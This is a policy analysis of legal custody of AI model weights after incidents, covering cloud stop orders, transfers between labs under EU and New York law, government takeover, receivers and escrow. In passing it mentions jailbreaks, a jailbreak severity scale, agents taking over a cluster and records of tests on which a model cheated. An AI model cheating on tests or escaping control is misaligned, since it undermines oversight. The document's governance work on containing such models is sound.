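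Cloud companies might be able to help with stolen weights if the thief needs to rent computers. The developer could give them hashes of the stolen files, but the hashes won't match if the thief changes the file format. Unusual demand for computing power isn't a reliable sign either, because a few servers can run even a very large model, and many ordinary customers rent that many. Information about the thief, such as a payment account or a known network address, would probably be more useful.

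A state that steals weights can run them in its own data centres, where foreign cloud companies have no control. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights eighth. Both measures are meant to prevent theft, because custody rules can do very little after it.

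### A duty to stop and hold on official order

Perez proposes an emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure layer, including at cloud companies. A custody version would require a cloud provider to stop a named model on official order, then keep its copies and logs unaltered until the authority or a court decided what to do with them.

The main objection is that the authority may be wrong. After the June directive, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found. Every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The accused company ran these tests itself, but the results are specific enough for others to check. If the results are right, the government stopped Fable 5 for a capability that was already widely available.

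A cloud company can't settle such a dispute in an hour, and it would be a poor judge of its own competitors. It should check who issued the order and exactly what it covers, then comply while the developer appeals. The duty should forbid deletion, because a mistaken deletion can be permanent, unlike a mistaken pause, which wastes time and money. Emergency orders should lapse quickly unless renewed, as Perez recommends, and the authority should publish its reasons for each renewal.

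Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. An authority could require a score before renewing an order, as part of the reasons for renewal. The authority should do the scoring itself or appoint someone independent, because most of the scale's named drafters sell models.

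Orders can also be forged. In 2021, hackers posing as police obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with fake emergency requests. A forged stop order could take a company's main product offline for hours. Cloud providers should accept orders only from a short list of registered officials and confirm each one using contact details they already have.

Harm to other customers depends on whether the cloud provider disables a single model, an account or a whole cluster. Disabling Fable 5 on Bedrock left Opus 4.8 and the rest of the service running. If a developer rents the machines, cutting off its whole account could also stop its safer models, its security monitoring and the logs that investigators need. The order should therefore cover only the named model at first, and extend to an account or cluster only if that fails. This will sometimes be too slow, for instance when agents have taken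 over the cluster, and the authority should then be able to order a wider stop at once.

Some customers need continued service when access to an AI system is restricted. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer exempts approved emergency services and energy companies from a new limit on requests, and discusses alternative systems with critical customers who aren't on the approved list. An exemption makes sense for a limit on use, but it would defeat a quarantine. In a quarantine, the cloud provider should have a tested alternative ready, as Fable 5 did by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

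Storing 2 terabytes of model weights costs roughly $40 a month, at about two cents per gigabyte. Keeping a large cluster idle to preserve its memory could cost thousands of dollars an hour, so the cloud provider should copy the memory and release the machines. If the order proves mistaken, the authority should pay these costs, which would give it a reason to keep orders narrow.

The duty is hardest to design for foreign copies. At launch, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock from Virginia and Stockholm, so it probably had a copy of the weights in Sweden. Anthropic requested the worldwide suspension in June. If the US government had instead ordered AWS to disable the Swedish copy, AWS could have done so, but European customers would have lost a service because of a decision they had no right to challenge. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said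 it was assessing what the directive meant for EU citizens.

Moving the evidence would cause more conflict than stopping the model. The US CLOUD Act can require American providers to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would break EU or national law. Model weights are mostly non-personal data. A provider subject to both laws could seal the copy where it is and notify both governments. The American authority could then ask its European counterpart to order the model stopped under Article 93 of the AI Act and to let investigators examine the copy in Stockholm.

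Ordering cloud providers to stop offering a model only works between governments that cooperate. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American clouds could stop offering it if the US government told them to, but they could not stop a Chinese cloud from running it.

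## Handing a model and its duties to another organisation

Sometimes another organisation must take over a model after an incident, for example because the developer has repeatedly failed to secure it or is about to close. The weights are easy to move, since 2 terabytes fit on one drive, but the legal duties don't move with them. Most of those duties depend on what a company did with the model (trained, sold or changed it) rather than on who has a copy.

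### When another company becomes the provider

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants. The tool sends its requests over an API, so the company never needs the weights, but it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This is the Act's term for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or education, or with a safety role in regulated products. A data centre that only stores a sealed copy of the same weights doesn't become a provider.

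Article 25 of the Act contains the rule. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

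A laboratory that received a copy of a hiring system only to guard it would not become its provider. It might become the provider by repairing the system, if the repair counted as a substantial change. Schnurr explains that this depends partly on whether the original safety assessment anticipated the change. A repair after an unexpected incident is quite likely to be unanticipated.

Once another company becomes the provider, the first provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It must still cooperate closely with its successor. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what this includes where relevant:

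- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before the amendment took effect, Schnurr complained that the scope of this help was undefined. The list defines part of that scope but sets no deadline. Schnurr also found no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may not know that it owes anyone help.

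A provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to screen job applicants, but after an incident it could leave the new provider with no right under this rule to a list of known failures. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model or components, with no such opt-out. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that has used the opt-out still owes help under that agreement.

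These duties are not yet binding. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

### Duties for the underlying model

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Article 25 covers AI systems, so it doesn't transfer the duties of the company that provides the general-purpose model inside one. If a software firm built a hiring tool on Fable 5, the firm would be responsible for the tool, but Anthropic would still have to document the model, secure it and report serious incidents.

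The Act is much less clear about what happens when a developer hands over the model itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A laboratory that receives a finished model has neither developed nor commissioned it. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A safety repair might use 1 percent, which is far below that threshold.

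On this reading, the original developer could still have a legal duty to protect a model it no longer holds, while the laboratory holding it would have no such duty under these rules. A court might avoid that result, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Anyone planning a handover before a court settles the question should write the security duties into the order or the contract.

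New York considered a rule on transferring frontier models but dropped it. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that, under an earlier New York State Senate text, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient would have become the "large developer" and taken on all the duties that followed. The rule would have been clear for a sale but of little use after an incident, when a developer may well give up custody and keep ownership.

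The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving "its" models within 72 hours, but the law doesn't specify whose model it is after a transfer. A recipient that has never begun training a frontier model may have no duty to report.

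### What a contract can shift

When a developer hands a model to another laboratory, their contract can settle who does which work, who buys insurance and who finally pays for a mistake. It can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, and it usually can't release either company from a duty to a regulator. The one exception in Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies when a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, in which case the two may agree to divide the provider's obligations differently. The Act has no such exception for a company that substantially modifies a system or gives it a new, high-risk purpose.

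Alder remains responsible for harm that happened before the transfer. A person whom the model injured in March can sue Alder in June, even if Birch took the weights in May. American courts normally don't hold a buyer of assets responsible for the seller's liabilities, unless the buyer agreed to take them on or the sale was a disguised merger or a way to escape creditors. If Birch buys the whole of Alder, though, the company it acquires still has its old liabilities.

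It is harder to decide who should pay when an old flaw causes harm after the transfer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets out the EU's new product liability rules, covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the rules extend to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists an exception for damage caused by a part the modification did not affect.

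That exception works well for a car, where an engineer can point to the original brakes. Further training can change every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part to point to. Birch could keep an unmodified copy of the checkpoint Alder delivered, and give both that copy and the further-trained model the inputs that led to the harm. If both misbehave equally often, the flaw was probably there before the transfer.

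Several companies can also each be liable for all of the same damage. If a court awards €10 million and Alder is 70 percent to blame, the injured people can still collect everything from Birch, which must then try to recover €7 million from Alder. A promise by Alder to cover Birch's losses is worthless if Alder is bankrupt, so Birch should ask for insurance or money held in reserve. Only individuals can claim compensation under these EU rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on contract law or the ordinary law of negligence.

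### What must travel with the weights

Birch can't keep the model safe if it receives only the weights. It also needs:

- The harness and system prompt. OpenAI's tests after the July incident suggest that the same model can be far more dangerous in a different harness.
- The safeguards. A laboratory that received Fable 5 without its filters would in effect have Mythos 5.
- The monitoring tools, with their settings and past alerts. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is fitted to that model, so Birch's existing monitors may not work on it.
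- The known failures, including successful jailbreaks, tests on which the model cheated, and repairs that didn't work. This file would help an attacker, so it needs nearly as much protection as the weights.
- The incident records, with the custody log and any preservation notices or subpoenas that still apply.
- The keys that decrypt the weights. Alder should cancel the model's passwords for outside services, because Birch can't know who else has them.
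- The list of copies and derivatives, including any that Alder knows about but can't reach.

The amended Article 25 covers the known failures and much of the technical documentation. It doesn't mention keys, lists of copies or incident records, and it leaves trade secrets protected, so Alder could resist parts of a request. An order made after an incident should therefore name each item.

Birch also needs people who know the model. A document can record that a filter sometimes fails, but the engineer who built it may know which three repairs Alder tried and why each made things worse. A regulator can order a company to hand over files but can't make its engineers work for a competitor. Alder could lend Birch some of them for a few weeks, and Birch should record its interviews with them. Engineers who fear blame for the incident may leave things out, so Birch should check their accounts against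 the logs.

### A worked handover

No AI law provides for the handover described here. Suppose a future law lets a regulator order one, and that Alder has twice failed to keep a model in quarantine. The regulator orders Alder to hand the model to Birch, which will guard and study it but may not offer it to customers. The responsibilities could be divided as follows:

| Day | Step | Possible failure | Who answers for it |
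|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The regulator approves Birch | Birch's security is too weak | The regulator for its check, and Birch if it gave false information |
| 11–15 | Alder lists every copy | The list omits one | Alder |
| 16 | Birch checks the hashes | A file arrives damaged or altered | Alder |
| 17 | Alder transfers the key | Someone steals the key | Alder until Birch confirms receipt; then Birch for its own copy |
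| 18 | Both companies sign the transfer | The record omits a duty | Alder, which keeps any duty not listed |
| 18–48 | Both companies hold copies | The weights leak | The company whose copy leaked, or both if nobody can tell |
| 49 | Alder removes its copies | Another copy turns up later | Alder, unless it came from Birch |

Before approving Birch, the regulator inspects its building, screens its staff and asks how it will pay for several years of storage. Alder may object that Birch, a competitor, will learn Alder's secrets. The regulator could then keep Birch's product teams away from the model or choose another laboratory. Alder continues to guard the model in the meantime.

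Alder then lists eleven copies of four checkpoints. A technician from the regulator compares the list with the storage logs and finds a twelfth copy on a test server. Alder adds that copy to the list, and the regulator makes Alder search again before anything is transferred.

On day 16, a courier delivers the four encrypted checkpoints on a drive, and Birch hashes the files. One hash doesn't match Alder's list because the drive has a fault, so Alder sends a replacement the same day. Birch can't yet tell whether the files contain the right model, because they are still encrypted.

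The key travels by a separate route, so anyone who steals the weights from the courier can't decrypt them. Birch decrypts the weights on a machine with no outside connection, hashes them again and compares the results with hashes that the regulator recorded at the start of the quarantine. Birch then encrypts its copy with a new key that Alder doesn't have. Birch should answer for its own copy from the moment it confirms that it has the key, because it can then run the model even though it hasn't signed anything.

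The companies sign at 14:00 UTC on day 18, which fixes the moment of transfer, as in the nuclear rules. The signed record includes the hashes, the documents delivered and a named owner for every continuing duty. Birch takes over reporting new incidents and answering investigators' questions about the model. Alder remains responsible for the original incident and for the copies it still holds. The regulator signs too, because the companies can't reassign a public duty on their own.

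For the next 30 days, Alder keeps one sealed copy in case Birch's copy fails, and lends Birch three engineers. Suppose the weights appear on a file-sharing site on day 30. The two companies' copies are identical, so the leaked file doesn't show where it came from, though the access logs might. Birch could have made its working copy identifiable by very slightly changing a few thousand weights, which would barely affect the model's behaviour. But a thief could erase such a mark by rounding the weights, and Birch must leave its master copy unmarked because that copy is evidence.

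If nobody can trace the leak, both companies should be liable to anyone it harms and split the cost. This is harsh on whichever company was careful, but it gives both a reason to keep reliable logs. A shorter overlap would reduce the risk but give Birch less time to discover that something is missing.

Alder can't just delete its last copies on day 49, because it may have a duty to preserve evidence or may need the model to defend itself in court. The authorities and courts involved must first agree that Birch's copy is enough, and Birch must let Alder's experts test it under supervision. Alder then deletes its copies and destroys its keys while the regulator's technician watches. Since nobody can prove that no other copy exists, Alder's responsibility for unlisted copies should have no end date.

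Some failures will only appear later. Suppose that after six months, during one of Birch's tests, the model damages another company's network through a failure that Alder had seen before but left off its list of known failures. If Birch's precautions were inadequate, Birch has to compensate the other company, and it can then claim the money from Alder for breaking the agreement.

### Transfer to a government

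A government, rather than a second laboratory, could take over the model. Public debate is mostly about taking over whole companies, and people use "nationalisation" for several different arrangements. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which discusses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A LessWrong discussion of *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and suggests that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

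The best-known American proposal to compel a transfer concerns ownership of AI companies. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, Senator Bernie Sanders announced an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI companies, payable in their own stock. The public would own half of each company, but the companies would still hold their models.

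No AI statute in the United States or the EU appears to require a developer to hand over a model's weights to a government or another company. The AI Kill Switch Act and Article 93 of the EU's AI Act cover stopping or withdrawing a model. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise defence contracts, but seizing a model would go much further. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

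Supporters of a transfer can argue that a developer has a conflict of interest because it earns money when its model runs. A government also has public authority, which a rival laboratory lacks. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise no company can replicate. Such intelligence would help a custodian work out who might try to steal the model. But OpenAI was arguing for federal rules, which don't require the government to hold any weights.

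Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Financial failure is a stronger case for public custody, because a bankrupt developer can't pay its guards or security engineers. A court-appointed receiver might maintain security without nationalising either company.

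A government may be less independent than it looks. If it owned half of Alder, it would earn money when Alder's models ran, so it would have the same reason as Alder to want an early restart. The American Action Forum similarly warns that a government with shares in the dominant companies might protect them from rivals. Governments are also customers, and a defence ministry that wanted to use a sealed model could press the agency holding it to open the seal.

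Concentration of power is the most serious risk. A government that took the model could be its regulator, owner and most powerful user at once. It might also use a minor incident as a pretext to take a model from a company it was already fighting. Suspicions about the administration's motives in June make this worry more reasonable. A law could limit the danger by requiring a judge's approval and forbidding any use of the model except investigation, but outsiders would find it hard to detect secret military use.

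Governments don't always guard digital weapons well, either. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, one of the most secretive agencies in the United States. Within weeks, others used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. This is a good reason not to assume that a public agency is safer than a developer. It doesn't show that a developer would do better, though, and OpenAI's record in July was poor.

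The lack of expertise is easier to fix. Private contractors already run American nuclear weapons laboratories for the government, and the agency could similarly hire contractors who know AI models. This would cost a lot, and the contractors might come from the same few companies that the agency is supposed to be independent of.

The government would probably also have to pay the owner. The Cato Institute (2026) cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that Sanders's plan for government equity would likely violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation while President Trump was himself considering public stakes.

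It is unclear how much a government should pay for a model's weights. If it only takes a copy, the developer still has the model but may lose some of the value of being the only holder. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer would have a reasonable claim to compensation. The price would also depend heavily on the date. According to Schneier on Security, frontier models lose their value within months, and a model that a regulator has already banned may be worth very little. A government could therefore pay less by banning a model before taking it. The law should prevent this by having an independent valuer set the price as of the day before the ban, with a deduction for any danger the developer caused.

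The risks of transferring a single model to a government after an incident mostly outweigh the benefits, because a regulator can get independence more safely by holding one share of the key and directing the tests. Government custody makes sense if the developer can't or won't guard the model and no suitable laboratory will take it. The holder should then be a civilian agency that has no use for the model, and its custody should end on a fixed date unless a court extends it.

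## Outside custodians: courts, receivers and escrow agents

When a developer is bankrupt, disqualified or in dispute with the authority, someone else may have to guard its model or keep it running. No AI law provides for such a custodian, but the rules for arrested ships, failed banks and failed internet registries do:

| | Arrested ship (US) | Failed bank (US) | Failed internet registry |
|---|---|---|---|
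| Who appoints the custodian | A US marshal, or the court | The agency that licensed the bank | ICANN, which coordinates internet names |
| What the custodian may do | Guard and maintain the ship | Run, sell or close the bank | Run five basic functions |
| Who pays | Whoever asked for the arrest, who can recover the cost if the court sells the ship | The bank's assets, then an insurance fund | The registry's operator, if it recovers |
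| What starts the role | A claim against the ship and a court's warrant | A finding that the bank has failed or is close to failing | An outage limit, the operator's request or the end of its contract |
| What ends it | Security for the claim, a release order or a sale | A sale or liquidation | The operator's recovery, or the end of its contract and any transfer to a successor |

### Arresting a ship

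Someone with a claim against a ship, such as an unpaid fuel supplier, can ask a federal court to arrest the ship so it can't sail away before the case ends. Under the federal rule, printed in U.S. Reports' *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the marshal takes possession of the ship for safekeeping. If that is impracticable, the marshal attaches a copy of the court's papers to the ship and gives another to whoever has possession of it. The marshal can also ask customs not to let the ship leave port.

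The custodian is often someone who already works on the ship. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Supplemental Rule E.6 Custody of Vessel*, the marshal appoints the captain or another officer who accepts the responsibility, unless the court allows someone else. Anyone with an interest in the ship can later ask the court for a substitute custodian but must satisfy it that the candidate is responsible.

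*LR E.1* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan lets loading, unloading and other normal work continue on an arrested ship unless restricting the ship is necessary to keep it safe. The marshal can also let the ship move between berths without a new court order.

Custody costs give claimants a reason not to arrest a ship lightly. The marshal can require the party that requested the arrest to pay costs as they arise, and claimants who join later contribute. In the Southern District of New York, *Local Admiralty Rule E.2* divides the marshal's bill in proportion to the claims. If one claim is for $3 million and another is for $1 million, the first claimant pays $30,000 of a $40,000 bill and the second pays $10,000. If the court sells the ship, it normally repays custody costs from the proceeds before it pays other creditors.

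The owner has two quick ways to get the ship back. It can demand a prompt hearing at which the claimant must justify the arrest, according to the federal rule as reproduced by Justia. It can also post a bond, which replaces the ship as the source of payment if the claimant wins.

### Taking over a bank

Unlike a ship's custodian, who looks after one object, a bank's receiver takes over the whole business. The receiver is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits. One trigger for receivership is tangible equity below 2 percent of total assets, according to the law firm Maslon. For a bank with $100 billion in assets, that threshold is $2 billion, so the authorities can act while the bank still has some equity.

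The *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* gives a bank's receiver all the rights, titles and powers of the bank and its shareholders, officers and directors. The transfer happens by operation of law, so nobody at the bank has to sign anything. The receiver can give orders to staff and collect loans at once, and suppliers generally can't cancel their contracts just because a receiver has been appointed.

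If a sudden closure would hurt customers, the FDIC can move the business into a temporary "bridge bank". A bridge bank normally lasts up to two years, but can be extended three times by a year each. When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, the FDIC had a bridge bank open by Monday. The FDIC offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay, and sold most of the business about two weeks later.

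The FDIC also requires large banks to write resolution plans, which describe the services, systems and people that a receiver would need. Neither a plan nor a threshold based on the bank's accounts can predict when the bank will fail. Silicon Valley Bank was well above the 2 percent limit on its published figures, but it failed because customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

### Keeping an internet registry running

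Each internet ending, such as .shop, has a registry operator that keeps the master database of names under it. If the database vanished, the owners of those names could lose their websites and email. ICANN, a nonprofit, contracts with the operators, and its *Registry Agreement* (2026) requires them to deposit their data with an escrow agent every day. Sunday's deposit must be complete, but on other days operators may send only the changes.

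The agent has 24 hours to check each deposit and report the result to ICANN. If a deposit fails the check or doesn't arrive, the agent must warn both ICANN and the operator. ICANN has to approve the agent beforehand. The operator pays the agent's fees, but ICANN can pay an overdue bill and reclaim the money, so the escrow can continue if the operator misses a payment.

The operator keeps ownership of its deposits while the contract lasts. If the agent releases them to ICANN during that time, ICANN gets a permanent licence to use them, but only to run, maintain or transfer the registry. The agent must release the deposits within 24 hours if, for example, the operator becomes insolvent or the contract ends.

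Data alone would not keep websites online, so ICANN also has emergency operators under contract. It can activate one when a registry reaches any of these limits, listed in Nominet's *Emergency Rescue*:

| Function | Limit in one week |
|---|---|
| DNS, which directs users to the right server | 4 hours of downtime |
| DNSSEC, the digital signatures that show DNS answers are genuine | 4 hours of downtime |
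| EPP, the system that retailers use to register and change names | 24 hours of downtime |
| RDAP, the public directory of registrations | 24 hours of downtime |
| Data escrow | Any of several events that entitle ICANN to the deposits, such as eight days without a valid full deposit |

According to ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator*, the three emergency operators are Nominet and the Canadian and Chinese national registries. They provide only the basic functions, not extras such as web hosting. The original operator can return once it shows ICANN that it can do the job and pays the costs of the emergency.

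Funding is the weak part of the current scheme. An earlier version of the contract, reproduced in Law Insider's *Continued Operations Instrument*, required operators to secure enough money for three years of basic service if the contract ended within its first five years. The 2026 contract no longer requires this. ICANN can still charge an operator that wants its registry back, but it will probably struggle to collect anything from a bankrupt one.

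Few emergencies have tested the scheme. Domain Incite's *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry* describes the first case, .wed, whose operator went out of business in 2017. In 2024 Nominet took over .nowruz, which had barely a dozen names, according to Domain Incite. *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* (Murphy, 2024) reports that four more endings from the same company followed, all dormant. These cases show that ICANN is willing to use its power, but they are weak evidence that an emergency operator could cope with millions of names.

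### A bankrupt developer whose model hospitals use

Suppose 200 hospitals use an AI model to summarise patients' records, and its developer runs out of money. No agency would step in as the FDIC does when a bank fails. In the United States the company would probably go to a bankruptcy court, where its managers or a trustee would have to protect the creditors' interests. The weights might be its most valuable asset, so there would be pressure to sell them to the highest bidder, even one with poor security. When a hospital goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints an ombudsman to protect its patients, but that rule is unlikely to cover a company that only supplies the hospital's software.

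American bankruptcy law protects some customers. If a bankrupt company abandons a licence for intellectual property, the licensee can usually keep using the property and can enforce a related escrow agreement, but it can't make the company provide support or updates. A hospital that sends its requests over an API may have only a contract for the service, which has stopped, and no licence to the weights.

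A bridge company would help these hospitals more. A court could appoint one from a list of pre-approved operators at the health regulator's request. As with ICANN's emergency operators, its job should be narrow. It would keep the current version running, guard the weights and preserve the logs, but it wouldn't train new models or look for new customers. Like a bank's receiver, it should take over the developer's rights automatically, so it could use the developer's cloud accounts on the first day.

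The cost would be modest for a service of this size. If the model needs 40 servers with eight chips each, at $3 per chip per hour, computing would cost about $700,000 a month. Twenty engineers and security staff at $25,000 a month each would add $500,000. Six months would cost about $7.2 million. The hospitals' normal fees might cover much of this, and the developer could set aside the rest in advance, as registry operators once had to do.

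An outage limit would be a poor trigger on its own. Four hours without a model could be too long for an emergency department, and the bridge company would need more time after that to start. Hospitals therefore need their own backup procedure for the first hours. The regulator should also be able to act before the service fails, such as when the developer has less than 90 days of funding left for computing and security. Developers could hide a shortage, so the rule should also let them ask for help early, as ICANN's contract does.

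The bridge company's role should end when a buyer with adequate security takes over the service or the hospitals have moved to another model. It should end by a fixed date in any case, perhaps a year after the appointment. Otherwise hospitals might keep postponing the move, and the company could end up running an ageing model for years.

ICANN's scheme assumes that the service is worth keeping, which may not be true after an AI incident. If the model gave dangerous advice and the resulting lawsuits bankrupted its developer, the bridge company should quarantine the model and switch the hospitals to another. The developer's plan should name that replacement, and the hospitals should test it before they need it.

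### A developer barred from its own model

A developer might instead be solvent but barred from its model, for example because it has twice failed to keep it in quarantine. Ship arrest is a better precedent for this case than bank receivership, because it lets a court take custody of one asset without changing who owns it or taking over the whole company. The court could appoint an outside laboratory as custodian, while the developer kept ownership of the model and continued its other business.

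The default of appointing the captain also makes sense for AI in some disputes. If two companies are fighting over who owns a model, the developer's head of security could guard it, answering to the court for that task. This would be cheap and avoid moving the weights. It would be a bad choice if the developer had been barred because its security failed.

The right to a prompt hearing is probably the most useful rule to borrow. The authority would have to justify its prohibition within days, while the model stayed sealed. Anthropic could have benefited from such a hearing after the June directive.

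The bond is less useful for AI models. It works for ships because the claimant ultimately wants money, which can replace the ship as security. A court could accept a bond for a model in a dispute about unpaid debts. It should refuse one if the authority fears that the model is dangerous, for example that it will help people attack hospitals, because no sum would make the model safe to release.

Seizing a single drive would achieve little if copies of the model were running elsewhere. The custodian would need some of a receiver's powers, including the right to order cloud companies to stop the developer's copies. A court could limit these powers to the barred model, so that the custodian couldn't interfere with the developer's other products.

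Courts may already be able to appoint an outside custodian in some cases. California's Unfair Competition Law explicitly lets a judge appoint a receiver if necessary to prevent unfair competition, and the state sued OpenAI partly under that law in November. The news reports of the lawsuit don't mention a request for a receiver. A judge would probably want evidence that OpenAI had disobeyed ordinary court orders before appointing one, and might doubt that a receiver with no AI expertise could do the job.

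A federal agency might already have the model when a court wants to secure it. Under the *Supplemental Admiralty Rules* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the marshal leaves property in this situation with the official who has it and tells that official not to release it without a court order. This suits model weights well because it doesn't create another copy.

A bar might also turn out to be wrong, so any permanent transfer should wait until the developer's appeal is decided. Under its February draft of the registry contract, ICANN (2026) can activate a temporary emergency operator as soon as an outage passes the limit. But if it wants to take a registry away permanently for breach of contract, and the operator challenges this in time, it has to wait for mediation and arbitration. An AI authority could likewise seal a model immediately but give it to another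 company only if the appeal failed.

### Depositing weights in escrow

Software escrow is an established business. A customer that depends on a program asks its supplier to deposit the source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Some agents now offer the same service for AI models.

Escrowed source code is often enough to keep ordinary software running, because the customer can hire programmers and run the program on ordinary servers. A hospital that received 2 terabytes of model weights could do little with them. It would need suitable chips, the software that spreads the model across them and people who had run such a system before. It would also need the harness and safeguards that have to accompany any model. ICANN's deposits are more useful because they follow a standard format and the emergency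 operators already run similar registries. Frontier developers mostly write their own software to run their models, so another company couldn't take over as easily.

A deposit therefore needs a realistic test. Once for each major release, staff from an approved emergency operator could try to start the model using only what is in the deposit, without the developer's help. They could do this at the developer's site, so nobody has to decrypt the weights elsewhere. If the test fails, the developer can fix the deposit while it still has the engineers to do so.

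The agent should also check that the deposit is the model that customers actually use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes a method that could be adapted for this. A trusted cloud provider compares the hash of the model it is about to run with one the trust has on record. This doesn't work if the developer uses its own hardware, so in that case the trust could send questions to the running model and check that the probabilities it gives to possible answers are close to the expected ones. An escrow agent could make the same comparison using the deposited copy.

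Model weights change only when the developer releases a new version, so depositing them daily would be pointless. The safeguards can change much more often. A deposit of Fable 5 made in June would have had outdated filters by July, even though the weights were still current. The developer could deposit the weights with each release and send the smaller safeguard files whenever they change.

Theft is the main objection to escrow, as it is to custody by an authority. If each of two sites has a 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, storing the weights at both raises the chance of at least one theft to almost 4 percent. The real increase could be larger, because an escrow agent is unlikely to have a frontier developer's security budget, and one that held several companies' models would be a very attractive target. *AI Security Priorities* describes protecting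 weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field.

Encryption reduces this risk if the agent can't decrypt the file alone. ICANN's agents can read their deposits because they have to check them, but an agent holding weights should have only the encrypted file and at most one share of a split key. The agreement should also cover official demands for the weights. ICANN requires its agents to report a subpoena, unless the law forbids it, and to leave time for a challenge. A similar clause would let the developer contest a demand before the agent complied.

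A government might seize assets held in escrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to make its promises about AI believable. The United States would give assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The paper warns that a country with powerful AI might be able to steal the assets back, though the third party might be able to destroy them first. An escrow agent holding evidence of an incident shouldn't be able to destroy it.

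Putting weights in escrow also can't restrain a developer the way a deposit of money can, because the developer still has its own copy of the model, whereas it couldn't spend $10 million held in escrow. A court that wants a developer to have something to lose should therefore ask for money.

An extra copy of the weights is often unnecessary. If a cloud company already runs the model, it has the weights and the machines, and the hospitals mainly need someone with the authority and knowledge to keep the service going. The developer could deposit the operating instructions, a share of the key and a signed agreement that lets an emergency operator step in. That would add much less risk than another set of weights. A separate encrypted copy makes more sense when all the existing copies are on the developer's own machines, because creditors could seize those machines or the power company could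 cut off their power.

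## Ending custody: restart, return or destruction

In 2026 the US government decided when two of Anthropic's models could return to service, and OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its own models. Neither had a legal procedure to follow. Perez describes the return of Anthropic's models as a staged reopening that depended on evidence, a step that current rules on stopping AI barely cover.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

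The two models returned in stages:

- On June 26, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On June 30, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On July 1, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government could approve Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, so its return depended on what its safeguards would block. After June 30, Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other partners could use Mythos 5.

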